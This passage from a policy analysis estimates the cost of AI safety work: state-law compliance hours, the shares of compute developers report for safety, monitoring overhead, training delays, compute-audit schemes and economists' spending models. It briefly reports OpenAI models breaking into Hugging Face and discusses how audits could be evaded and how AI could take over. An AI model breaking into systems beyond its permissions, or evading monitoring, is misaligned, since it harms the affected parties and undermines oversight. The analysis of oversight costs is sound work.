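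*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a list of tasks that Claude produced, appears to be one of the outputs behind that range. Its stated total for the first year is 2,100 to 2,800 hours, but the tasks add up to 1,900 to 2,600. The error is larger for later years, where the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600 hours and the tasks add up to 800 to 1,115. The top of Rinehart's range for later years is also 1,600, so he seems to have used the stated total without adding up the tasks.

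The list is still more informative than the total. It includes 400 to 600 hours for writing the safety protocol, 100 to 150 for setting up a way to report incidents, and 300 to 400 for choosing an outside auditor, preparing for the audit and publishing the report. At $195 an hour, the audit work would cost a developer about $59,000 to $78,000 on top of the auditor's fee. Claude's figure is a guess, but it suggests that the staff time missing from Brundage and colleagues' audit prices is fairly small compared with a fee of $300,000 or more.

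The law has changed since Rinehart made his estimate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed in March 2026, is closer to SB 53, California's law for frontier developers. New York still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that both laws now define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even $548,000 is only about 0.1 percent of that threshold. The incremental cost should be lower still for a developer that already complies with SB 53, because it can reuse much of that work.

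Nobody seems to have published a comparable hours estimate for SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls this approach "very light-touch" and notes that the law doesn't set standards for how developers should manage the risks. A developer that already publishes most of this information may have little to add.

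In response to opponents' concerns, legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Brundage and colleagues put the lowest price of a moderately deep audit at $1 million, almost twice the highest estimate of the cost of first-year staff time for the RAISE Act. Dropping the audits may therefore have saved developers more money than all the other changes to the bill.

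## The compute, staff and time that AI developers give to safety

Frontier developers run the computers and pay the staff, so they can measure what their safety work uses instead of estimating it from a list of tasks. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a few such figures. The figures measure actual use, not how much would be enough. Most are percentages of different totals, which makes them easy to misread.

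### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reports how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, the only week measured.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, but news reports disagree about what it measures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work used about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven R&D, the research that AI agents direct. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* give the same account. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), however, AI-driven R&D made up 12 percent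 of all R&D compute.

Mint's version is very probably right. Three outlets writing in three languages reported it the same way within days of the post. Only EconoTimes differs, and it published five weeks later. A Bloomberg report also treats both numbers as safety shares. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the range at 6 to 12 percent, depending on the type of research.

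But Ghaffary and Scripps News describe this as the share of Anthropic's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring", which is misleading in two ways. The percentages are shares of R&D compute, which presumably excludes the computers that serve customers. Monitoring is also only one kind of safety work. Infobae's examples are alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluation tests.

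The choice of reading changes what the numbers imply. Suppose Anthropic's R&D used 1,000 units of compute that week (an invented figure). On Mint's reading, safety took 60 of them. If AI-driven research used 250 units (also invented), 30 of those went to safety, or 12 percent, which is three times the 4 percent share in the rest of R&D (30 of 750). On EconoTimes' reading, AI-driven research used 120 units, and nobody can tell how many of those went to safety. A reader of the Bloomberg version might think that up to 12 percent of everything Anthropic runs, including its customer service, is used to watch for misbehaviour.

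Even the plain 6 percent depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. A test of whether a model can break into a computer also shows how well the model writes code. If such tests took 2 percent of R&D compute (an invented figure), counting them as ordinary research would cut the safety share to 4 percent.

A week is also a short sample. If a large training run stopped and total R&D compute fell from 1,000 units to 600, the share going to the same 60 units of safety work would rise from 6 to 10 percent. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down together. According to Infobae, it also says that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts uses almost no compute, so a low share of compute doesn't by itself mean a low share of effort.

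### Comparing 20 percent with 6 percent

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a figure of about 20 percent, which looks three times as large. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company was running a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, and that the system adds this much to the compute cost of the work it covers. Monitoring generally means that software checks what an AI system is doing and passes anything worrying to people. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the new system.

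The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. The table shows a hypothetical developer that uses 1,000 units of compute in a week: 380 to serve customers, 600 for R&D and 20 for monitoring. Safety research takes 36 of the R&D units, and the monitoring covers 100 units of high-risk research.

| What the developer could report for the same week | Arithmetic | Share |
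|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, compared with the work it covers | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| Safety research, as a share of R&D | 36 ÷ 600 | 6% |
| Safety research and monitoring, as a share of all compute | 56 ÷ 1,000 | 5.6% |
| Safety research, as a share of all compute | 36 ÷ 1,000 | 3.6% |
| Monitoring, as a share of all compute | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2% |

This developer could accurately report the same monitoring as either 20 percent or 2 percent. The 20 percent is also less compute than the 6 percent, at 20 units against 36. If the monitoring covered all 600 units of research, it would use 120 units, more than the 36. To compare OpenAI with Anthropic, a planner would need to know how much of OpenAI's work the monitoring system covers.

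OpenAI has also said that it moved 5 to 10 percent of compute to safety. This figure is the amount moved, while Anthropic's 6 percent is the total share given to safety. If the invented developer moved 5 percent of all its compute from other research to safety, its safety research would grow from 36 units to 86, or about 14 percent of R&D compute. A developer of the same size that had been doing no safety research would have 50 units after the same move. If the 5 percent referred to R&D compute alone, the move would be 30 units instead of 50.

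Compute is probably the main running cost of monitoring, because people review very little of what the software checks. Mint reports that each week Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most urgent cases. If each case took two hours to investigate (an invented figure), human review would cost about $1 million a year at the rate of $195 an hour used earlier. That estimate excludes the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the monitors.

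### Moving staff and delaying training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two commitments, one of time and one of staff, that aren't counted in any compute percentage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

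That is about as many people as the whole technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute. At IFP's loaded cost of $351,000 per person a year, 100 people cost $35 million a year. Anthropic surely pays more than the federal scale behind that figure, so the true cost could be two or three times as much.

However, Anthropic already employed these people, so its payroll may not have changed. Reported safety spending would then rise by $35 million while total spending stayed the same. The company loses the work they would otherwise have done. Most of the first group came from the teams responsible for pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and running finished models. Moving them may mainly delay the next model, so a planner who adds the value of their lost work to the cost of the delay could count the same loss twice.

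Staff counts will also become less informative as AI does more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of R&D spending, roughly the part that pays for things like computers instead of employees. If that share keeps rising, a developer could move a tenth of its researchers to safety and still leave most of its research capacity where it was.

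The delay is harder to cost than the staff. One way to set out the calculation is:

*cost of delay = profit lost or postponed + cost of idle staff and computers − value of what the delay makes possible*

The table uses an invented example in which the next model earns $10 billion in profit, spread evenly over the year before its successor replaces it. The first row discounts later profit at 10 percent a year.

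| What a six-week delay does | Arithmetic | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes back this model and its successor equally | $10 billion × (1 − 1.1^(−6/52)) | $0.11 billion |
| Pushes back this model only, so it sells for 46 weeks | $10 billion × 6 ÷ 52 | $1.15 billion |
| The same, and rivals win a tenth of the remaining profit | $1.15 billion + 10% of $8.85 billion | $2.04 billion |

The cost varies by a factor of almost 20, although the delay is six weeks in every row. The effect of competition is the hardest part to judge. According to Mathur, Amodei called the six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up nearly half its lead, unless the rival also slowed down, in which case Anthropic might lose none of it.

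An estimate for society would treat the last row differently. When a customer leaves Anthropic for OpenAI, OpenAI gains most of what Anthropic loses, so the two companies' losses can't simply be added. Society loses whatever good the better model would have done in those six weeks, but gains any reduction in risk. That reduction is the reason for the delay, and nobody has measured it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, so there is no known past loss to use as a guide.

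OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July and internal tests in August suggested that the unreleased Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Constantin reports that staff used the time to strengthen and red-team the company's research systems. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept some of its computers busy with smaller training jobs and evaluations, so the cost of idle equipment was lower than the length of the pause suggests.

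KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and was giving up income from it, whereas Anthropic's delay in training postponed both spending and income.

A costly delay may still be too short. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that even the safety practices Anthropic holds up as an example to other companies are "woefully inadequate". How much the company gave up can't settle whether he is right, because it doesn't measure how much safer the model will be.

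### Shares that people have proposed

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of July 2023, it committed 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It did so partly because it planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to run it on alignment.

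Less than a year later, the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that its compute never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*).

OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given safety a small share of its later compute, because "secured to date" fixed the base in July 2023. If the company's capacity doubled every year (an invented rate), from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, a fifth of the original capacity would still be 20 units, or 2.5 percent of the fourth-year total.

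In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that this funding should be comparable to the funding for making AI more capable, and estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Their call for comparable funding is a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of how much research the safety problems need, and the share of publications doesn't measure spending.

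The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, wants the US government to set a minimum share of compute that developers must give to safety. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that developers should use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research that they publish, or donate that compute to outside safety organisations. At least 70 percent would serve customers, leaving no more than 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted it all on ordinary research, and would rise once the rules were working.

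The project's main aim is to slow AI development, so the 25 percent is partly a suggestion for what companies should do with the computers they would no longer use to build stronger models. The project also argues that some safety research needs a lot of compute, for experiments and for better monitoring, but it gives 25 percent as an example and doesn't calculate it from a list of experiments.

The table applies each share to the invented developer from before, with 1,000 units of compute and 600 of them in R&D.

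| Share | Share of what | Units for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's observed 6% | R&D compute | 36 |
| AI Futures Project's starting minimum, 5% | All compute | 50 |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, 20% | All compute, if the base had kept up with growth | 200 |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' one-third | R&D budget, if compute is divided like money | 200 |
| AI Futures Project's later minimum, 25% | All compute | 250 |

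Here 20 percent of all compute and one-third of R&D compute are the same amount. They would differ if the developer served more customers. With 700 units for customers and 300 for R&D, one-third of R&D compute would fall to 100 units, while 25 percent of all compute would still be 250 units and would take up five-sixths of R&D compute.

All three proposals are ratio estimates, but none is based on a comparable developer's experience, since no developer is known to have reached such a share and found it sufficient. Some economists have instead tried to derive the best share from models of risk.

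### Logging and auditing compute

A minimum share for safety gives a developer a reason to relabel its research instead of changing it. The invented developer, with 36 units of safety research, would need another 214 to meet a 25 percent minimum. It could switch 214 units of other work to safety research, which would be a large sacrifice, or it could call that work safety. Much of the relabelling wouldn't require an outright lie if, as AI Futures Project expects, most research mixes safety with other work.

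Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to make this harder. Each company would keep a database of everything its AI chips do, measured in chip-hours. An entry for a research job would record who owned it, when it ran, and which chips, code and data it used. It would also identify any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. An entry for work done for a customer would identify the account and the model, and record whether the output later went into training. Because a new chip does more in an hour than an old one, the company would convert all hours into those of a standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100.

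AI systems and people would then sort the work. Dean and Larsen count any job that makes AI more capable as "capabilities", even if it also makes AI safer. They don't try to define safety. They publish an example of the result, and add separate categories for idle computers and for customer data that the company trains on.

| Use of compute in Dean and Larsen's example | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
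| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% |

In this example, non-capabilities R&D uses 4 percent of all compute but about 6 percent of R&D compute, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Including the software that checks for misuse would raise its share of all compute to 8 percent. In a slowed-down version of the example, which Larsen and Dean's blog version also shows, non-capabilities R&D rises to 11 percent of all compute and capabilities R&D falls to 19 percent. Non-capabilities work would then use 37 percent of R&D compute, just above the one-third that Bengio and Hinton asked for.

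The company would publish these shares perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its chip conversion rates and an estimate of its errors. It would also describe a random sample of around 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. Checking the samples needn't cost much. If each project took four hours to check (an invented figure), the samples in 26 reports a year would take 3,120 hours, or about $608,000 at $195 an hour.

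The sample would be more likely to catch heavy relabelling than light relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent. This assumes that the descriptions are honest and that reviewers recognise capabilities work. The sample also can't catch work that the company hides elsewhere, such as on another firm's computers. Dean and Larsen count outside compute and misclassification among the evasions that worry them most, partly because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

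Larsen and Dean don't think the basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, it is much smaller than the shift they want to verify, from 66 percent for capabilities (including the customer work used in training) to 20 percent. But it is larger than the entire 4 percent for non-capabilities R&D in their example. The audit could then confirm that a company had cut its capabilities work by more than half, but not that it had doubled a small safety programme. They also roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. With the same error, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

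Estimates of safety effort depend as much on how capabilities work is defined as on how it is logged. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still slows AI progress when companies reorganise or rename their work to avoid it. They would rather count harmless research as capabilities work than miss useful capabilities research, and they accept misclassifying work that uses little compute. This approach suits a cap on capabilities, but the work left outside the definition is a poor measure of safety effort because it would exclude safety research that also improves a model.

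AI Futures Project prefers to avoid the distinction. Its plan would require a developer to publish the results and nearly all the code from the compute it counts as safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods, because publication would reveal them, and this would make the safety work less relevant to the models people use. Auditors could approve exceptions to the publication rule. Even so, the project assumes in its own model that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety would speed up capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent to capabilities directly.

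Audited logs would have uses beyond a minimum safety share. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs them, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitored.

A law that applies only above a certain amount of compute or spending, as the Illinois audit law does, reverses the incentive to relabel work, because a developer near the threshold gains by leaving work out of the total. Counting safety tests towards that total would penalise the developer for running them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting cost and compute in ways that are hard to game and don't discourage responsible risk management. A company subject to both kinds of law might want to count the same test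 as safety work under one and leave it out of its total under the other, so an auditor would need to see both sets of accounts.

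## Economists' estimates of how much society should spend

Economists have tried to derive the right amount of safety spending from the size of the possible harm and how much of it money could prevent, whereas proposals to give safety a fifth, a quarter or a third of developers' resources are mostly judgements about priorities. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds a case for spending at least 1 percent of US GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considers. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, puts that at more than $310 billion. This is about 3,700 times the $84 million in IFP's budget for the US testing centre.

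### What removing a 1 percent risk is worth

US government agencies value each life saved at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and it reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

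Jones applies the same figure to the risk that AI kills everyone:

*1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person*

This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment would protect decades of life, so people could spread it over many years. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He sees little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

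The $100,000 is a willingness to pay, the most a person should give up to remove the whole risk. Setting a budget also requires knowing whether anyone can remove the risk and what that would cost. Suppose spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, which would be worth $50,000 per person. In a hypothetical effective programme, each $10,000 spent per person halves the removable risk that remains, while a hypothetical ineffective programme needs $50,000 per person for each halving.

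| Next payment per person | Risk removed (percentage points) | Value of the reduction | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective programme, first $10,000 | 0.25 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Effective programme, second $10,000 | 0.125 | $12,500 | Yes |
| Effective programme, third $10,000 | 0.0625 | $6,250 | No |
| Ineffective programme, first $50,000 | 0.25 | $25,000 | No |

People should spend about $20,000 each on the effective programme and nothing on the ineffective one, although their willingness to pay is $50,000 in both cases. (Working dollar by dollar instead of in steps gives $17,900 and zero.)

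Jones writes the stopping rule as a first-order condition, an equation that holds at the best level of spending:

*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V*

The left side is the value of the last dollar of consumption that people give up. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much an extra dollar lowers the risk of extinction, V is the value of people's lives after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. If we ignore the discount, an extra dollar per person is worth spending only if it cuts everyone's risk of death by at least one in 10 million. There are 340 million Americans, so an extra $1 billion must cut the probability of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million.

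The best budget is normally well below the willingness to pay, because each further dollar usually buys less safety than the one before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Gordon and Loeb's result that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss it protects against. The effective programme comes close to this limit, since $17,900 is 36 percent of $50,000.

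### Jones's model and its results

In the model, people face one dangerous period, at the end of which humanity either dies out or survives. Until then they divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk, which falls as follows:

*risk = permanent part + removable part × (1 − ξ)^(years' worth of GDP spent)*

The effectiveness of spending is ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones runs the model with one set of baseline values, then with 10 million random combinations of values.

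| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

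At the baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one input at a time gives results from 5.9 percent of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also value one future generation the size of today's population.

Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent. If the extinction risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs where optimal spending is zero falls to 13 percent.

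Jones gives an approximate test for when the best budget is zero, with willingness to pay measured in years of GDP and T standing for the length of the period:

*spend nothing if ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1*

In the baseline case, a person now aged 40 will have 30 years left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of average consumption after discounting. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is then worth about 0.6 years of GDP, and the test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

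Jones has become more cautious about the conclusion. In a January 2025 draft he wrote that spending at least 1 percent of GDP "is optimal" in most scenarios, but by March he wrote only that it "can be justified".

### An apparent error in the cost

Under Jones's baseline result, the recommended programme would cost more than three times what it is worth. Jones measures the value of a life in years of average consumption, at $56,000 a year, and treats consumption and GDP as equal. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 per person at $7.5 million a life. The programme would also use 1.58 years of GDP, far more than the Gordon-Loeb limit of about 0.22 years, which is 37 percent of 0.6 years.

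The likely cause is that the equations include ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. Solving them that way reproduces the 15.8 percent, as well as Jones's results for periods of five and 20 years. This explanation is an inference from the March 2025 paper. The abstract of the version published as a book chapter keeps the 1 percent conclusion.

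The table compares Jones's results with a recalculation that includes the cost of every year. It changes one input at a time from the baseline.

| Case | Jones's result (share of GDP per year) | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| One year's GDP eliminates 80% of removable risk | 12.5% | About 0 |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
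| One future generation included | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Extinction risk of 5% | Not given | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 10% | Not given | 15.8% |

A rough calculation suggests that, with the correction, optimal spending would be zero in more than four-fifths of the simulations, instead of one-third. Jones's inputs then support his totals only if people think the risk is several times higher than 1 percent, care about future generations, or expect safety work to be much cheaper than he assumes. The correction doesn't show that safety spending is wasteful.

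### Testing the weakest inputs

Many AI researchers think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and some economists doubt the reasoning behind them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, a response to the conference where Jones presented the paper, argues that such a system would have no need to kill us, because we would find it too valuable to threaten. That argument covers only the risk from the system itself. Jones also includes people who use AI to design a lethal virus, and Gans wants more attention paid to malicious use.

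Economists have even less evidence about how much spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that halving the removable risk takes a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, but he has no data to base this on. The next table counts the cost of every year and varies that amount, keeping the rest of his baseline.

| Total cost of halving the removable risk | Best spending per year, for ten years |
|---|---|
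| $31 trillion | 0 |
| $3.1 trillion | About $630 billion |
| $310 billion | About $170 billion |
| $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| $1 billion | About $1.4 billion |

The best budget is zero when safety is very expensive and hundreds of billions of dollars when it is moderately expensive. When safety is cheap, the best budget is much smaller than that, because a few billion dollars remove nearly all the risk that money can remove. An optimist and a pessimist about safety research could therefore both argue for less spending than someone in between.

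Gans thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down a lot, and he doesn't expect that to happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, most of the cost of reducing the risk would be the lost benefits of better AI, and spending more on safety research would achieve little.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a separate model and find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even at the low end of experts' risk estimates. Like the $100,000, this figure is a willingness to pay, and it becomes a budget only if that amount can buy complete safety.

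The world may also have too few people to spend the money well. At IFP's loaded cost of $351,000 per person per year, $310 billion would employ about 880,000 people for a year, or 440,000 if half the money went to computers. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred people worldwide working full-time on outside safety evaluations. Jones's model doesn't limit spending by the number of people available, and its formula gives the same result whether money is spent in the first year or the tenth.

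If the danger is close, the number of qualified people could limit useful spending long before willingness to pay does. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, puts global spending on AI safety at just over $100 million in 2024. If spending doubled every year after that, a rate assumed for illustration, it would total about $205 billion over ten years, or roughly 7 percent of what Jones's 1 percent of GDP would provide. Over five years it would total about $6 billion, or 0.4 percent.

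### Is extinction worth the sum of its deaths?

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of the paper, calls its core message "incontrovertible" but questions its prices. Jones values extinction by adding up the value of each life, and Chevalier doubts that societies behave this way. She looks at asteroids, which could also wipe out humanity. She puts the total cost of US asteroid defence, generously, at $3 billion, and guesses that it halved an annual risk to Americans of about 2.4 in a million. Counting ten years of the lower risk gives the value that this spending put on a life:

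*$3 billion ÷ (1.2 in a million × 10 years × 340 million people) = about $0.75 million per life*

Chevalier's figure is a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. It is probably too low, because her calculation assumes that an asteroid big enough to destroy a city would kill every American. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises her figure to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's.

Low spending on asteroid defence may understate how much people value survival. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small risks, and notes that 60 percent of Americans in one survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. Her calculation is better evidence of how much governments will spend than of how much they should.

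She also points out that Jones doesn't say who would pay. If the US paid to make AI safer, every other country would share the benefit without paying. If it slowed its own AI development instead, countries that wanted the economic gains might speed up and undo some of the reduction in risk. The best budget for the world could therefore be much larger than what any one government would choose to spend.

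A commenter on the forum post raised a different objection, questioning why anyone should pay up to $10 million to save a life when charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, can do it for about $5,000. The post's author replied that Jones used the US government's own method for valuing American lives to persuade policymakers, not to find the best use of a charitable donation. The reply is fair, but a donor who can spend money anywhere still has to compare AI safety with those charities, which Jones does not do.

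### Gan's model of compute

Developers divide computing power as well as money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which other use of compute should shrink to allow more safety research. He models one developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At these shares, the developer's AI in the model takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top human experts.

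During those 18 months, people could permanently lose control of AI. Part of the danger builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability, and part comes with each step to a higher level. Knowledge from safety research reduces all later danger, so gaining it earlier protects people for longer.

A regulator chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, subject to two constraints. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, and no capability milestone can arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay represents the risk that a rival catches up.

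Taking compute for safety work from customers reduces their service immediately but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and at the split Gan examines, it removes 25 percent more danger per unit of compute. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that the developer can give them once capability research is finished. Which source takes less from customers for the same reduction in danger therefore depends on how much of the developer's compute they could use at that point.

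| Customers' share of compute after research finishes | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if research gives up compute | The same, if customers give it up | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.062 | 0.084 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Equal |
| 45% | 0.111 | 0.084 | Research |

Gan's funding threshold is 63.5 percent. Above it, the compute for extra safety research should come from customers, and below it, some should also come from capability research.

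If customers give up the compute and the split stays constant, safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the probability to 51 percent. Safety's share then starts at more than a third of all compute and is back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. If the probability starts at 25 percent instead, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. The drops from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent both come from removing about 49 percent of the total danger that builds up over the period, so they are not separate evidence.

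Gan makes clear that these percentages are calculated from assumed parameters. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25 percent from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Gan had no measurement of how well safety research works, so he chose its productivity to fit a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The final figure is 51 percent under that judgement, 58 percent if the pause would lower the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if it would lower the risk to 30 percent.

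The assumption that danger ends when the AI overtakes the experts matters even more. In one of Gan's tests, the danger continues after that point, and a constant split with the same limit on lost services leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

The threshold also changes with the inputs. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, it should give up some no matter how much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Based on those accounts, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent. The threshold also depends on how quickly extra service loses value for customers.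 If that value declines more slowly than Gan assumes, the threshold falls to 43 percent. If it declines faster, the threshold rises above 100 percent, so capability research should always give up some compute.

Gan's starting point of 5 percent for safety may be too high. He supports it with Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent, but that is a share of research compute, while his is a share of all compute. Gan assigns 55 percent of all compute to research, including the 5 percent for safety, so safety gets about 9 percent of his research compute, compared with about 6 percent at Anthropic.

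### From a national total to a testing budget

Economists' totals are far larger than any testing budget, partly because they cover everything that might reduce the risk, including alignment research, computer security, regulation and slower development. Testing is a small part of this, and it makes people safer only if somebody acts on the results.

Jones's rule can still provide a rough check on a testing budget. At $10 million for each of 340 million lives, spending $84 million on the US testing centre is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 40 million. IFP's figure of $850 million would need to lower it by about one in 4 million. Nobody can measure changes this small, so Congress can't use the rule to choose between the two budgets, even though both reductions look easy to achieve.

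The method also doesn't show which safety work to fund. Jones treats all spending as one product that is equally effective throughout, so his equations give the same answer whether the money pays for biological tests, auditors or better locks on a data centre. Gan separates safety research from other uses of compute but doesn't divide it into projects. A developer that followed his constant split would give safety 14.8 percent of its compute, but it would still need to choose experiments and have the staff to run them.

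## How the estimates differ and how to choose or combine them

Each of the eight cases estimates something different, so a planner would learn very little from ranking their results from cheapest to most expensive. The table shows what each estimate covers and which input changes it most.

| Case | Question | Method | Adequacy standard | Unit | Who pays | Result | Most influential input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
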